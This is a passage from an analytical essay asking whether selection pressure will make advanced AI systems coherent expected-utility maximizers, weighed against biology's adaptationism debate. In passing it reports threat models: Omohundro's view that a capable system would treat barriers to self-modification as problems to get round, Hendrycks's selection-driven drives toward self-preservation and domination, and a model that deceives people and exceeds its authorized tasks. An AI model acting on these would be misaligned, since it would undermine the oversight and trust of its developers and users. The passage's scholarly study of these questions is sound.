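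That last step is weaker than it looks, because an error can be much easier to predict than to fix. Economists can predict that most people will make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, yet people keep making them. Arbital's claim is about systems that can change themselves, or whose makers can change them, far more easily than people can change. It may be right about those systems, but then the argument depends largely on how easy they are to change.

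### What Arbital concedes

Arbital lists several ways its argument could fail. A particular kind of optimization might be strong enough to produce a very capable system but certain to miss one kind of incoherence, which would then last if the system also left it in place. Some incoherence might do too little damage to be worth even a tiny amount of computing to remove. The final step assumes that if we find no incoherence in a system, we can treat it as coherent, though Arbital reports no known relevant case in which this assumption fails.

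The range of possible minds is also very large, so according to Arbital, some highly optimized designs would very probably look systematically incoherent to us. There might even be something better than probability theory and expected utility that humans haven't discovered. An agent that used it would violate the axioms, but we couldn't predict a specific violation without knowing the better theory.

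A system can also be powerful without being highly optimized. Arbital describes hypothetical developers who run a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power and prevent the result from modifying itself or building other agents. Arbital seems to treat this as an odd goal, but it is closer to current practice than that suggests, since developers have improved language models partly by applying more computing power to fairly stable methods. However, training is itself a form of optimization, so language models are at most a partial example of a powerful system that isn't highly optimized.

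Because of these gaps, Arbital advises developers not to base a safety plan on the assumption that advanced AI will be coherent, unless they have other safeguards.

### A force of unknown strength

Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, which would make the conclusion empty. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the theorems can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences, which an observer may get wrong.

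Grace's example is an assistant program that shops for a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes its owner can't attend. An outsider could describe these choices as coherent by supposing that the program enjoys talking to salespeople. But if it really has preferences for a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has wasted money by its own standards. The program, its maker and its owner then all have a reason to change how it chooses.

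Grace names three ways such reasons could have an effect: the agent may reform itself, the processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace works through only self-reform and expects the other two to be similar, but admits to not having thought them through. Competition, on which the selection argument mostly depends, is therefore among the less developed parts of this version.

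The routes may differ. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and an AI system that buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The system may be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but its owner still has a reason to change it, because its preferences don't match the owner's. As AI Impacts points out, makers want a system that shares their preferences, and it isn't clear that they have any further reason to want coherence. If the makers' own preferences are inconsistent, a system that matches them well could be inconsistent too.

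Where pressure toward coherence does change an agent, Grace expects the changes to be small. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a single price, such as twelve, rather than develop a new taste for something else. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively, which is why Grace thinks that pressure toward coherence is also pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, although computers have quickly learned to do other things that took humans that long. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

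### What does a selection process favor?

The theorems show that one way of choosing is worse than another, but they don't cover selection, so we have to add the claim that the better one will win. In *Selection Theorems*, johnswentworth (2021) proposed a research program to study that claim. A selection theorem is a result about the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine learning or the pursuit of profit will favor across a broad range of environments.

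The coherence theorems are among johnswentworth's examples, and so is the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to bet. Suppose that a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and doubles the stake on heads and loses it on tails. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time, wealth grows in the long run at a rate per bet of

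*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2 and growth of about 2.0% per bet. A gambler who stakes a fifth of their wealth on each bet acts as if maximizing the expected logarithm of money. Maximizing expected money would instead mean staking everything every time, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. A gambler who did this would have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

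Both gamblers are coherent, but this game almost always ruins the one who stakes everything. A third gambler, whose stake drifts between 15% and 25% from day to day, has no consistent attitude to risk. Growth is about 1.9% at either end of that range, so this gambler does nearly as well as the best one and far better than the one who stakes everything. In this game, selection depends much more on what an agent's utility function is than on whether it has one. The result would change if the third gambler faced a rival who could exploit the inconsistency, rather than only a coin.

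The coherence theorems also need assumptions about the agent. In a discussion below the post, Shah said that they have to be combined with something else, such as a money-like resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. johnswentworth agreed that the existing theorems have major problems, and said they fail to describe humans because of their hidden assumptions. One such assumption is that the agent has no internal state, such as a memory that affects its preferences. Without that assumption, an agent with an undominated strategy can behave like a committee whose members each have their own utility function, choosing so that no member could do better without another doing worse. Agents that learn to play games often have internal state, so a committee may be a better model for them than a single maximizer.

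Even a proof that coherent agents perform best would not show that a selection process will find them. johnswentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, argues that natural selection and machine learning find "broad" optima, meaning good designs that stay good after most small changes. If every slight variation on an excellent design works badly, a series of small improvements can't lead to it. Selection should also favor designs that still work when the environment changes a little. A system that works out what to do after seeing its situation can handle more situations than one with a fixed response, which may help the case for agents that plan but doesn't show that their planning will be coherent.

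### Where AI systems are selected

Bales gives three reasons for the premise that strong optimization will shape advanced AI. People will work hard to make the systems capable. Evolutionary algorithms will select for the most capable systems, and so will researchers and investors, who back the ones that do best. Developers will also use AI to improve AI, for instance by having it generate training data or discover better training methods.

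The selection takes place at several points, and Lewontin's principles suggest what to ask about each.

| Stage | What varies | What lasts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | The model's parameters, or its attempts at a task | The adjusted parameters | Lower error or higher reward in training |
| Choice among training runs | Data, designs and settings | The best model and the method that produced it | Test results and cost |
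| Release decisions | Finished models | The models a company offers to the public | The company's standards for ability and safety |
| Customers' choices | Rival products | The products that keep earning money, which pays for their successors | Usefulness for the price |

A gradient update is the basic step in training a neural network. The training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. Training usually involves one model rather than a population of rivals. Edouard Harris, commenting on johnswentworth's post, called this selection without competition. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the more successful attempts more likely, so the attempts do compete in a sense.

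During training, incoherence matters only if it raises the model's error or lowers its reward. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* similarly argues that training adjusts a system's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and that the system's own survival is not part of the objective. A model that wastes money on circular trades will do worse if its training includes trading for profit, but a model trained to predict human writing may do better by reproducing people's inconsistent choices. Bales therefore suggests that a trained system may come close to maximizing expected utility mainly in situations that resemble its training.

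When developers choose among training runs, they can compare whole models on longer tasks, which makes it easier to see waste that builds up over many steps. But they see only the flaws that show up in their tests. Developers who care about how well a model programs won't reject it for giving inconsistent answers about hypothetical lotteries.

Release decisions can work against a coherent model. A company might test whether a finished model behaves as its developers intend, and hold it back because it deceives people and strays beyond the tasks its users have authorized. A model could have both faults and still be perfectly coherent, since the axioms forbid neither. Customers will notice if an assistant overpays for a gym membership, but they may not object if it goes along with their own changes of mind.

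The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has made the most explicitly evolutionary case. As *The Selfish Machine* summarizes it, AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Coherence doesn't require these drives, and an animal may have all of them despite having inconsistent preferences. The drives and coherence are somewhat connected, because a system that competes for resources does better if it doesn't waste them. Grace thinks competition probably favors consistency in how agents value the resources they need to survive, which would still allow them to be inconsistent about other things.

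*The Selfish Machine* replies to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that AI development is closer to the domestication of animals. This is a better objection to Hendrycks than to Omohundro. Animal breeders can select against aggression, and developers can try to do the same with a drive to dominate. But the designers of a missile defence system want it to make consistent trade-offs, so their control over its development would make the system more coherent.

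### Agents that repair themselves

Omohundro considered selection by outsiders the weaker part of the argument. In the 2007 talk, he described a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the ones that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. Evolution makes animals rational only in situations that occur, and this one had been too rare to affect how birds evolved.

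A system that could examine and rewrite its own program could find and remove weaknesses before any rival exploited them, as long as the search did not take too many resources. Omohundro expected this to push such systems toward behaving as rational economic agents, whether they started as neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He thought trying to prevent self-modification would be hopeless, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to do what it could not.

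Several things have to be true before an agent will reform itself in this way. AI Impacts lists four:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in the relation between many preferences.
- The likely loss is big enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss makes the agent want to become coherent.
- The agent can alter its own preferences.

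The third condition is easy to overlook. The traveller who has paid $150 to return to Berkeley might decide that her preferences need fixing, but she approved of every ride, so she might also decide that losing the $150 was fine. Grace guesses that incoherent agents will often want to reform, but says it isn't clear that they should by their own standards. Bales doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to avoid exploitation, and instead bases the argument on the work that goes into developing them.

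Self-repair also differs from selection in the history it gives a trait, because a single agent could become coherent by repairing its own preferences, without rivals or descendants. Its coherence would resemble the shape of a coral that has grown to suit the current. The coherence would not itself be an adaptation, although the ability to repair preferences might be one.

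## Does the argument assume that every trait is an adaptation?

The argument does not assume that every trait is an adaptation. Someone could think that almost every trait of an AI system is a by-product of how people built it and still expect the system to be coherent. Gould and Lewontin criticized inferences from a trait back to a pressure, as when Barash saw aggressive bluebirds and worked out why selection would have favored aggression. The arguments from Omohundro and Arbital go from a pressure to a predicted trait, in systems that do not exist yet.

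*The Selfish Machine* may come closest to applying the biologists' dispute to this forecast, but it is about whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish, and it sets Omohundro's reasoning aside. The main objections to the coherence argument come from Rohin Shah, Adam Bales and others who started from decision theory or machine learning.

### Reasoning backward and forward

Inferring a pressure from a trait goes wrong when the trait often has other causes. Predicting a trait from a pressure goes wrong when something often stops the pressure from producing it. Let S stand for strong selection for coherence and C for coherence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a coherent system has been under such selection is

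P(S | C) = P(C | S) P(S) / [P(C | S) P(S) + P(C | not S) P(not S)]

Suppose that half of all systems undergo selection for coherence, that 90% of those become coherent, and that 80% of the others do too. Someone who predicts that a system under selection will be coherent will be right 90% of the time. Someone who finds a coherent system and concludes that selection caused the coherence will be right at most 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, of the time. If the rates are instead 5% and 0.1%, the prediction is wrong 95% of the time, yet about 98% of coherent systems have been under selection.

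With the first set of numbers, the prediction succeeds even though selection raises the chance of coherence only from 80% to 90%. The small size of this effect matters a lot to someone who claims that competition will make AI systems coherent, but not to someone who only wants to know whether they will be coherent.

The claim about competition requires empirical adaptationism, the view that selection is powerful and faces few constraints, but only about one trait, coherence. Coherent variants have to arise, selection has to favor them strongly, and nothing else about the systems can get much in the way. The first condition is easy to forget. Godfrey-Smith points out that biologists speak of the "power of selection" when they mean the power of variation and selection together. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful.

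AI differs from biology here because engineers can see that a coherent trading program would save money and set out to build one. The prospect of a benefit can therefore produce the variation, which it can't do in snails. But engineers who want a coherent program may not know how to train one.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober have proposed a more exact version of the claim. As Godfrey-Smith describes it, adaptationism is right about a trait if a model that leaves out most causes other than selection predicts the trait about as well as a fuller model. Applied to AI coherence, the test would compare predictions based only on what developers and customers reward with predictions that also use the training data and the network's design. Godfrey-Smith also suggests comparing two models of similar complexity, one that describes selection in great detail and one that describes it more roughly but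 includes something else.

Even very strong selection might not make every system coherent. When the best way to behave depends on what others are doing, selection can produce a stable mixture of types. Orzack and Sober count such a mixture as evidence against adaptationism, but Godfrey-Smith does not, because selection still explains the mixture. Orzack and Sober's standard is more relevant to a forecast about AI, because people want to know how a particular system will behave.

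### Is coherence a trait?

Gould and Lewontin warned that biologists can divide an organism into the wrong traits. A wolf's legs are a fairly safe choice, but coherence is less safe because it is a relation among an agent's choices rather than a property of any one of them. For example, a traveller can coherently prefer San Jose to San Francisco, but not if they also prefer San Francisco to Berkeley and Berkeley to San Jose.

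The number of these relations grows quickly with the number of options. Among 100 options there are 161,700 sets of three. If a coin flip decided the agent's preference within each pair, a quarter of those sets, or about 40,000, would be circular. An expensive taxi ride reveals one circle. The agent can break it by reversing one preference, but that preference also belongs to 97 other sets of three, some of which may become circular as a result. A process that removes losses one at a time therefore acts on thousands of small traits that affect one another.

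An agent could also score every option and choose the one with the highest score. Its preferences would then never be circular, because numerical scores can't rank options in a circle. The scoring procedure is a trait in the ordinary sense, since some systems may have it and others lack it, and developers can carry it over from one version to the next. Selection could favor the procedure directly if it arose.

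Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, which raises a doubt about whether coherence is a trait at all. Grace gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching. Its utility function might equal 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does at each point in the history of the world, and 0 otherwise. Grace notes that Richard Ngo agrees with Shah about this and that Eric Drexler has made a related argument.

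Bales shows that even circular trades can maximize expected utility, given a suitable utility function. An agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. Its preferences look intransitive, but perhaps it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2 and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences compare six different things, so they aren't circular. Bales concludes that if we know only that an AI system will act as if it maximizes expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do.

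This does more damage to the selection argument than to decision theory. Selection needs variation, and if every possible system is coherent, coherent systems have no incoherent rivals to beat. Proponents have to mean something narrower, and Bales thinks they should restrict which utility functions an AI system could plausibly have. (The credences need restricting too, because strange enough beliefs can also justify any behaviour.)

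Suppose we offer an agent a red ball twenty times, first for one blue ball, then for two, and so on up to twenty. It can accept or refuse each offer, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of response. Only 21 of them fit an agent with a fixed limit on how many blue balls it will give up for a red one, from refusing every offer to accepting every offer. The claim that the agent has such a limit therefore rules out nearly every pattern, while the broader claim that it maximizes some utility function over histories rules out none.

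The restriction needs a justification, though. Bales suggests studying the systems that current methods produce, or arguing that successful agents will probably have fairly simple utility functions because these are easier to compute with. Either way, a forecaster needs to know a good deal about AI before the theorems are useful. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to require very little such knowledge.

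Grace restores the content differently, by appealing to the agent's actual preferences. Two cars can both be parked for different reasons. In one, a couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other, a couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once the couple has settled the argument. The twitching creature may likewise change once it notices that its preferences conflict.

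This seems right about the cars, where we can ask the people inside. It is harder to apply to a machine, and Grace admits that it isn't clear what should count as a preference. Grace tentatively suggests that a preference tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition relies on behaviour again, but behaviour in many circumstances can tell us much more than a single history can. If someone suggests that the gym-buying assistant enjoys talking to salespeople, we can offer it the same memberships on a web page with nobody to talk to. If it still pays extra for a membership with morning classes its owner can't attend, that explanation fails. A defender could invent a new utility function to cover the web page too, but would need a new assumption for every test.

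Grace also says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, which is a narrower starting point than some proponents want. The arguments can't establish that an intelligent machine must want something. At most, they give a reason to expect a machine with conflicting goals to come to pursue them more consistently. Selection can bring that about only if systems differ in some specific inconsistency, such as paying different prices for the same thing, and the difference affects how well they do.

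### Defences that cannot fail

Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. Coherence arguments can lead people into some of the same habits. Inventing a new utility function whenever a choice doesn't fit the old one closely resembles inventing a new purpose for the zigzag edge of a shell.

Another defence is that the system isn't advanced enough yet. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod (2023) asked advocates to explain why animals, people and large AI models are not strongly coherent. Strong coherence requires more than obeying the axioms. The system's final goals must never change, and its decisions must approximately maximize one fixed utility function over states of the world. Someone whose tastes change with age fails that standard but may satisfy the axioms at every moment.

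One commenter replied to DragonGod that humans are a stage on the way to strongly coherent agents. According to this commenter, the shortest path from evolved animals to such agents runs through a species that develops industry, builds computers and uses them to make an AI more coherent than itself. If that AI still falls short, its successor will probably succeed. Costa and Bisol reasoned in a very similar way when they failed to find the adaptive pattern they expected and assumed there must be a different one. Finding an incoherent system can't refute the reply, because there can always be another successor. The commenter did expect people to build the first such AI soon, probably within the decade, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

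Arbital's version can avoid refutation in a subtler way. It predicts that humans will be unable to foresee any particular incoherence in an advanced system, so a defender can dismiss one that researchers discover later by pointing out that nobody foresaw it. Researchers can address this by finding a mistake in one model and predicting that a more advanced model will also make it. If such predictions keep proving correct for mistakes that are large and easy to fix, they will be strong evidence against Arbital's claim.

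Gould and Lewontin also objected to biologists who acknowledged other explanations and then ignored them. They quoted George Romanes, who complained in 1900 that Wallace never recognized any other causes, even though he didn't declare them impossible. Arbital does better than Wallace because it describes specific ways its argument could fail and warns developers not to rely on the argument alone.

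Protecting a theory from awkward evidence is sometimes reasonable. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) argues that the defects Gould and Lewontin found are essential features of research based on any "extremal" theory, meaning one in which some quantity is as large or as small as possible. For example, a physicist who assumes light takes the quickest path may see it bend above a hot road. Before giving up the assumption, she will look for something unusual about the air, and she will find that it is hotter and thinner near the ground, so light travels faster there. This is a reasonable defense of the theory because she can check the temperature with a thermometer, whatever she believes about light.

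Defenders of coherence can make the same kind of move if they accept the same kind of check.

| Defence of an incoherent system | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't advanced enough | Choose a measure of ability and a type of mistake, then compare successive systems | More able systems make the mistake just as often |
| It really wants something else | Use the proposed goal to predict choices in a new situation | It ignores the goal when offered it directly |
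| Avoiding the mistake takes too much computing | Give it more time or computing power | The mistake remains |
| The situation is too rare for training to have corrected it | Train it on many such situations | It still makes the mistake in them |

A defender who chooses the measure of ability after seeing the results is again telling stories to fit the results. So is one who moves to the next row whenever a check fails and never counts the failures. Bales's retreats are more honest because they weaken the conclusion. Bales goes from saying that advanced AI will avoid exploitation to saying that it will approximately avoid it, then that it will do so mainly in common or risky situations, and finally only that there will be some pressure to avoid it. The last claim is probably true, but it predicts so little that few results could count against it.

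### Dennett's defence of Pangloss

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that Gould and Lewontin had identified careless uses of adaptationism, which he considered a sound method. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), he recommended that people who study animals such as vervet monkeys adopt the intentional stance, which means treating the animal as if it has beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett argued that the intentional stance and adaptationism rest on allied assumptions, and that Gould and Lewontin's criticism showed the pitfalls of both but was not a fundamental objection to either.

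Dennett explained the connection more fully in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990). If John declines an invitation to a party, we look for a reason that seemed good to John. If a bird lays four eggs, an adaptationist supposes that four is somehow better than three or five, then asks what would have to be true about food, energy and survival to make it so. Archaeologists reasoned similarly about the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. They concluded that it was almost certainly a model of the heavens because its gear ratios would have made it a good one. Dennett claims that nobody can interpret anything without assuming that it is roughly well designed or roughly rational.

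Dennett agreed with Gould and Lewontin that someone can always invent a plausible story. But a story about why a bird lays four eggs also implies other predictions, such as what happens when food is scarce, which may be false. Dennett thought biologists learn little when every prediction holds, but when one fails, they ask what they have left out and may come to understand the bird's problem better.

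Applied to AI, this is a good argument for assuming coherence at the start of an investigation. An observer who attributes a goal to a system has to assume that its actions mostly serve that goal, or the attribution would be useless. Asking whether an assistant was responding to something the observer missed is also sensible before calling its choices inconsistent. But interpretation needs only rough coherence. We easily understand people who make the usual choices in the Allais paradox, even though no utility function fits those choices. Therefore, if the intentional stance works for a chatbot or a monkey, that is weak evidence that either satisfies the independence axiom.

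Dennett's defence also concerns designs that already exist, and he did not think it could be used to forecast new ones. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he wrote that selection can only filter, so an appropriate variant will spread if it arises, but nothing guarantees that it will arise. One of his critics had claimed that optimality principles predict how snails will evolve in response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett answered that the snails may or may not evolve the best response. If they don't, the parasite may wipe out the snails and itself, or the two may continue in a semi-stable cycle. He thought human designers have the same problem, since some engineers are set in their ways and may never think of the solution that looks obvious afterwards. So the best-known philosophical defender of adaptationist reasoning rejected the inference from "this would be best"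 to "this will evolve", which is the same direction of inference as in the coherence argument.

Dennett's method is no better at recovering a trait's history. He observes that old flat-irons now make much better bookends than irons, at least compared with modern irons. Someone who identified objects only by what they do best would call them bookends and be wrong about why anyone made them. Dennett accepted this because he thought an object's original purpose doesn't settle what it is for. That may be a reasonable view of function, but whether coherence is an adaptation or a by-product is a question about origins. An interpreter who tries to answer it by looking only for good design will make the mistake that Gould and Lewontin described.

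### Why an optimized thing need not be an optimizer

The coherence argument moves from the claim that strong optimization shaped a system to the claim that the system itself behaves like an optimizer. Evolution gives a reason for caution about this step. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Yudkowsky, who defends coherence arguments, borrowed their phrase and popularized the point among people who work on AI risk.

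*Thou Art Godshatter* considers an animal that eats sugary food in the autumn. The food becomes fat, which helps the animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't have to work this out, because an apple tastes good. When human ancestors evolved brains that could plan, they used them to get more of the things that already felt rewarding. That was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain to pursue reproductive success itself. People today still plan how to get sweet food, even when it is a chocolate bar and they already have too much fat.

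Selection may even favor a fixed rule over a calculation. Suppose the right response to a situation is worth 10 units. A rule gives the right response in 99% of cases and takes no time or energy, while a calculation always gives it but uses 0.2 units' worth of time and energy. The rule yields 9.9 units on average and the calculation yields 9.8, so the rule spreads. If the environment then changes so that the rule is right only half the time, its average falls to 5, but the animals that inherited it will keep following it until learning or further selection changes them.

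An animal that always eats the sweetest thing available is still coherent, because its preferences satisfy the axioms and it acts as if it maximizes sweetness. The example does undermine the assumption that a system will pursue whatever its training rewarded. Yudkowsky can hold both views without contradiction because coherence arguments don't specify what the utility function contains.

Incoherence arises when an agent chooses by several rules without a common scale. An animal might choose berries over nuts because they are sweeter, nuts over eggs because they are safer to collect, and eggs over berries because they are nearer. Each rule may have served its ancestors well where it evolved, but together the rules make the animal's preferences circular. If it seldom meets all three foods at once, or never loses anything by switching between them, there may have been no selection pressure to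 remove the circularity.

DragonGod speculates, with low confidence, that capable systems in general are more like this animal than like a maximizer. On this view, an intelligent system runs whatever computations went along with good performance in the past, and its values are influences on its decisions that vary with context. DragonGod's evidence is that humans and other mammals seem to value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these presumably evolved because they helped their ancestors reproduce. This is good evidence that selecting agents by a criterion doesn't make that criterion their goal, but weaker evidence of incoherence, because an agent could care about all these things and still trade them off at consistent rates.

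Some replies accepted much of this picture. One commenter expected agents with many context-dependent values to become more coherent over time, meaning that their values would interfere less with one another. But the commenter didn't expect them to become maximizers of a single quantity, because that would mean giving up things they already cared about. DragonGod made a similar point by asking a critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximizer of one simple utility function.

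Another commenter answered that agents who would refuse the pill might still build a machine that didn't need it. DragonGod replied that people can program such maximizers only in simplified virtual environments, and that they get more capable systems from search processes such as training and don't know how to design those systems directly. The commenter thought this might change within five years, and added that designers can always wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal, even if the result is inefficient at first. Such a machine would be coherent because its designers chose to add the loop, so it would not have to outcompete anything first.

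## Could coherence spread without being selected for?

Coherence could spread through AI systems even if it gave them no advantage, as long as it came with something that did. Philosophers of biology say there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes its bearers to succeed, and selection *of* everything that spreads as a result, including traits that made no difference to that success.

### Sorting marbles

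Elliott Sober illustrated the distinction in 1984 with a toy that holds balls of three sizes, each size in its own colour. Disks with holes in them divide the inside, and the holes get smaller toward the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, the small green balls fall to the bottom and the large red ones stay at the top. There is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through a hole.

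*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's retelling of the example. A filter has round holes, and in one batch of marbles all the round ones are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles pass through. A round green marble would have passed too, so the filter selects for roundness.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, discusses hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outlive animals without them, pumping and thumping both spread, but only pumping helps the animals survive.

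A developer might train twenty models and keep the one that programs best. If the models that program well also make consistent choices between gambles, the developer will probably end up with a consistent model, whether or not consistency helped it program.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that there can't be selection for one of two traits, and not the other, if the two always occur together. To say that evolution selected for pumping and not for thumping is to say what would have happened if the two had come apart. They thought that only two things could make such a claim true: a mind that had pumping in view, or laws about which traits selection favors. Natural selection has no mind. They also thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. They accepted that scientists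 can discover which trait causes survival, but denied that selection itself can distinguish the two. (Fodor later said that the book's thesis was only that there can be no theory of selection-for.)

Sober replied that selection for pumping means that pumping causes organisms with that trait to survive and reproduce better. Anyone who accepts the causal claim has therefore accepted the claim about selection. Biologists can test the causal claim in the same way that a drinker might test whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy, by trying each without the other. If two genes always occur together, biologists can disable one at a time.

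Dependence on circumstances doesn't rule out laws either. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of everything else, and there are still laws of gravity. Sober's biological example is Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If mating is random, sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and males outnumber females, selection favors producing daughters. Coherence theorems might support a similar conditional law, in which selection favors transitive preferences wherever circular trades are available and losing from them makes the trader less likely to be selected.

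Sober seems right about this, but when two traits always occur together, observation alone can't show which one was selected for. *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010) goes further and argues that the distinction between selection for and selection of has no objective basis, partly because biologists rarely have the data to apply it. But a shortage of data only shows that the cause is hard to find. AI developers can test for it more easily than field biologists can, since they can train a model to choose inconsistently between gambles and check whether it gets worse at programming.

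Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also pointed out that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, because a baker wants the smallest particles and a gold prospector wants the largest. Sober agreed about sieves, but thought that in nature survival and reproduction determine what is selected for. AI developers' aims don't determine what they select for. If a company wants an honest model but keeps the one that sounds most honest to its testers, it is selecting for sounding honest.

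### How much comes along?

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed biologists how to put numbers on the distinction. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, they were responding to Gould and Lewontin, and proposed that biologists measure selection instead of inventing adaptive stories. Their method uses the equation

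R = Gβ

where R lists the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. β lists the direct selection on each trait, meaning how much relative fitness changes with that trait while the others stay fixed. G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and of the covariances between them. For two traits, the equation becomes

R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

R₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose that capability and coherence each have a heritable variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.6. Selection favors capability with a strength of 0.5 and ignores coherence, so β = (0.5, 0). Then

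capability changes by 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

coherence changes by 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

Coherence rises by 0.3 in a single generation although nothing selects for it. It would rise even if selection worked mildly against it. For example, with β = (0.5, −0.2), capability would gain 0.38 and coherence 0.1. If the covariance were −0.6 and selection did not act on coherence, coherence would fall by 0.3.

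In real populations, the indirect effects can hide the direct ones. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger 2017) goes through an example from Lande and Arnold, who analyzed 94 bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. Direct selection favored large thoraxes (β = 0.58 in standardized units), but the survivors' thoraxes were on average slightly smaller than those of the whole sample, by 0.06 standard deviations. This was because direct selection favored short wings even more strongly (β = −0.74), and bugs with short wings tend to have small thoraxes.

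Arnold later compared garter snakes from inland and coastal California. He estimated that 49% of the difference in the number of tail vertebrae came from selection on the number of body vertebrae. The estimate depends on the assumptions that selection produced the difference and that G stayed constant throughout.

The method separates direct from indirect selection only among the traits that someone has measured, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out. An unmeasured cause can make a trait look as if it was selected for. Svensson's example is a bird whose males grow long tails when they are in good condition. Those males might also win more mates, even if females pay no attention to tails. Malte Andersson settled the question for the long-tailed widowbird by cutting and gluing tails, and the males with lengthened tails did attract more mates. Similarly, a large training budget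 might make an AI model both more coherent and more popular, even if no customers cared about coherence.

The biologist Alan Grafen objected that the method measures selection in progress, while most biologists want to know why a trait exists. Coherence might give no advantage among today's models because earlier selection has already removed the less coherent ones.

### From breeding to training

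Lande and Arnold separated selection, which happens within a generation, from the evolutionary response, which also depends on inheritance. The selection part of their approach applies well to choosing among finished models, because a company that picks one model from ten doesn't need to account for inheritance. If scores for capability and coherence follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.6, the most capable of ten models will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in capability and 0.92 above it in coherence. With only ten candidates, though, chance will make the winner less coherent than the average candidate about one time in seven.

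Inheritance is harder to carry over from biology to AI. The next generation of models will inherit the winner's extra coherence if it came from training data or a network design that the developers reuse, but not if it came from a lucky random starting point and they train the new model from scratch. G may also change whenever developers adopt a new training method, so a covariance from one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next.

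Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a single network's weights, has no breeding population and so no covariance between its members. It produces by-products because many behaviours depend on the same weights. Let *z*₁ measure capability and *z*₂ coherence, and let ∇*z* list how fast each changes as each weight increases. If a training step moves the weights by a small amount η in the direction ∇*z*₁, coherence changes by about

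Δ*z*₂ ≈ η ∇*z*₂ · ∇*z*₁

The product on the right is positive when changes to the weights that raise capability also tend to raise coherence. Suppose a network has only two weights, with ∇*z*₁ = (1, 0) and ∇*z*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.5 along ∇*z*₁ raises capability by 0.5 and coherence by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. These gains match those in the breeding example, although the network has no rivals or offspring. The shared weights act like a gene that affects two traits. Because the gradients change as the weights change, the link between the traits can strengthen, weaken or reverse during training.

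Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured something close to G in language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models, trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 of them, and tested each copy on all 66 in 11,188 scenarios where two values recommended different actions. A score of 0.5 means training on one value closed half the gap between the model's original adherence to another value and full adherence. A score of −1 means the model never follows the second value after training on the first. The effect of one value on another can differ from the effect in the other direction, whereas genetic covariance is symmetric.

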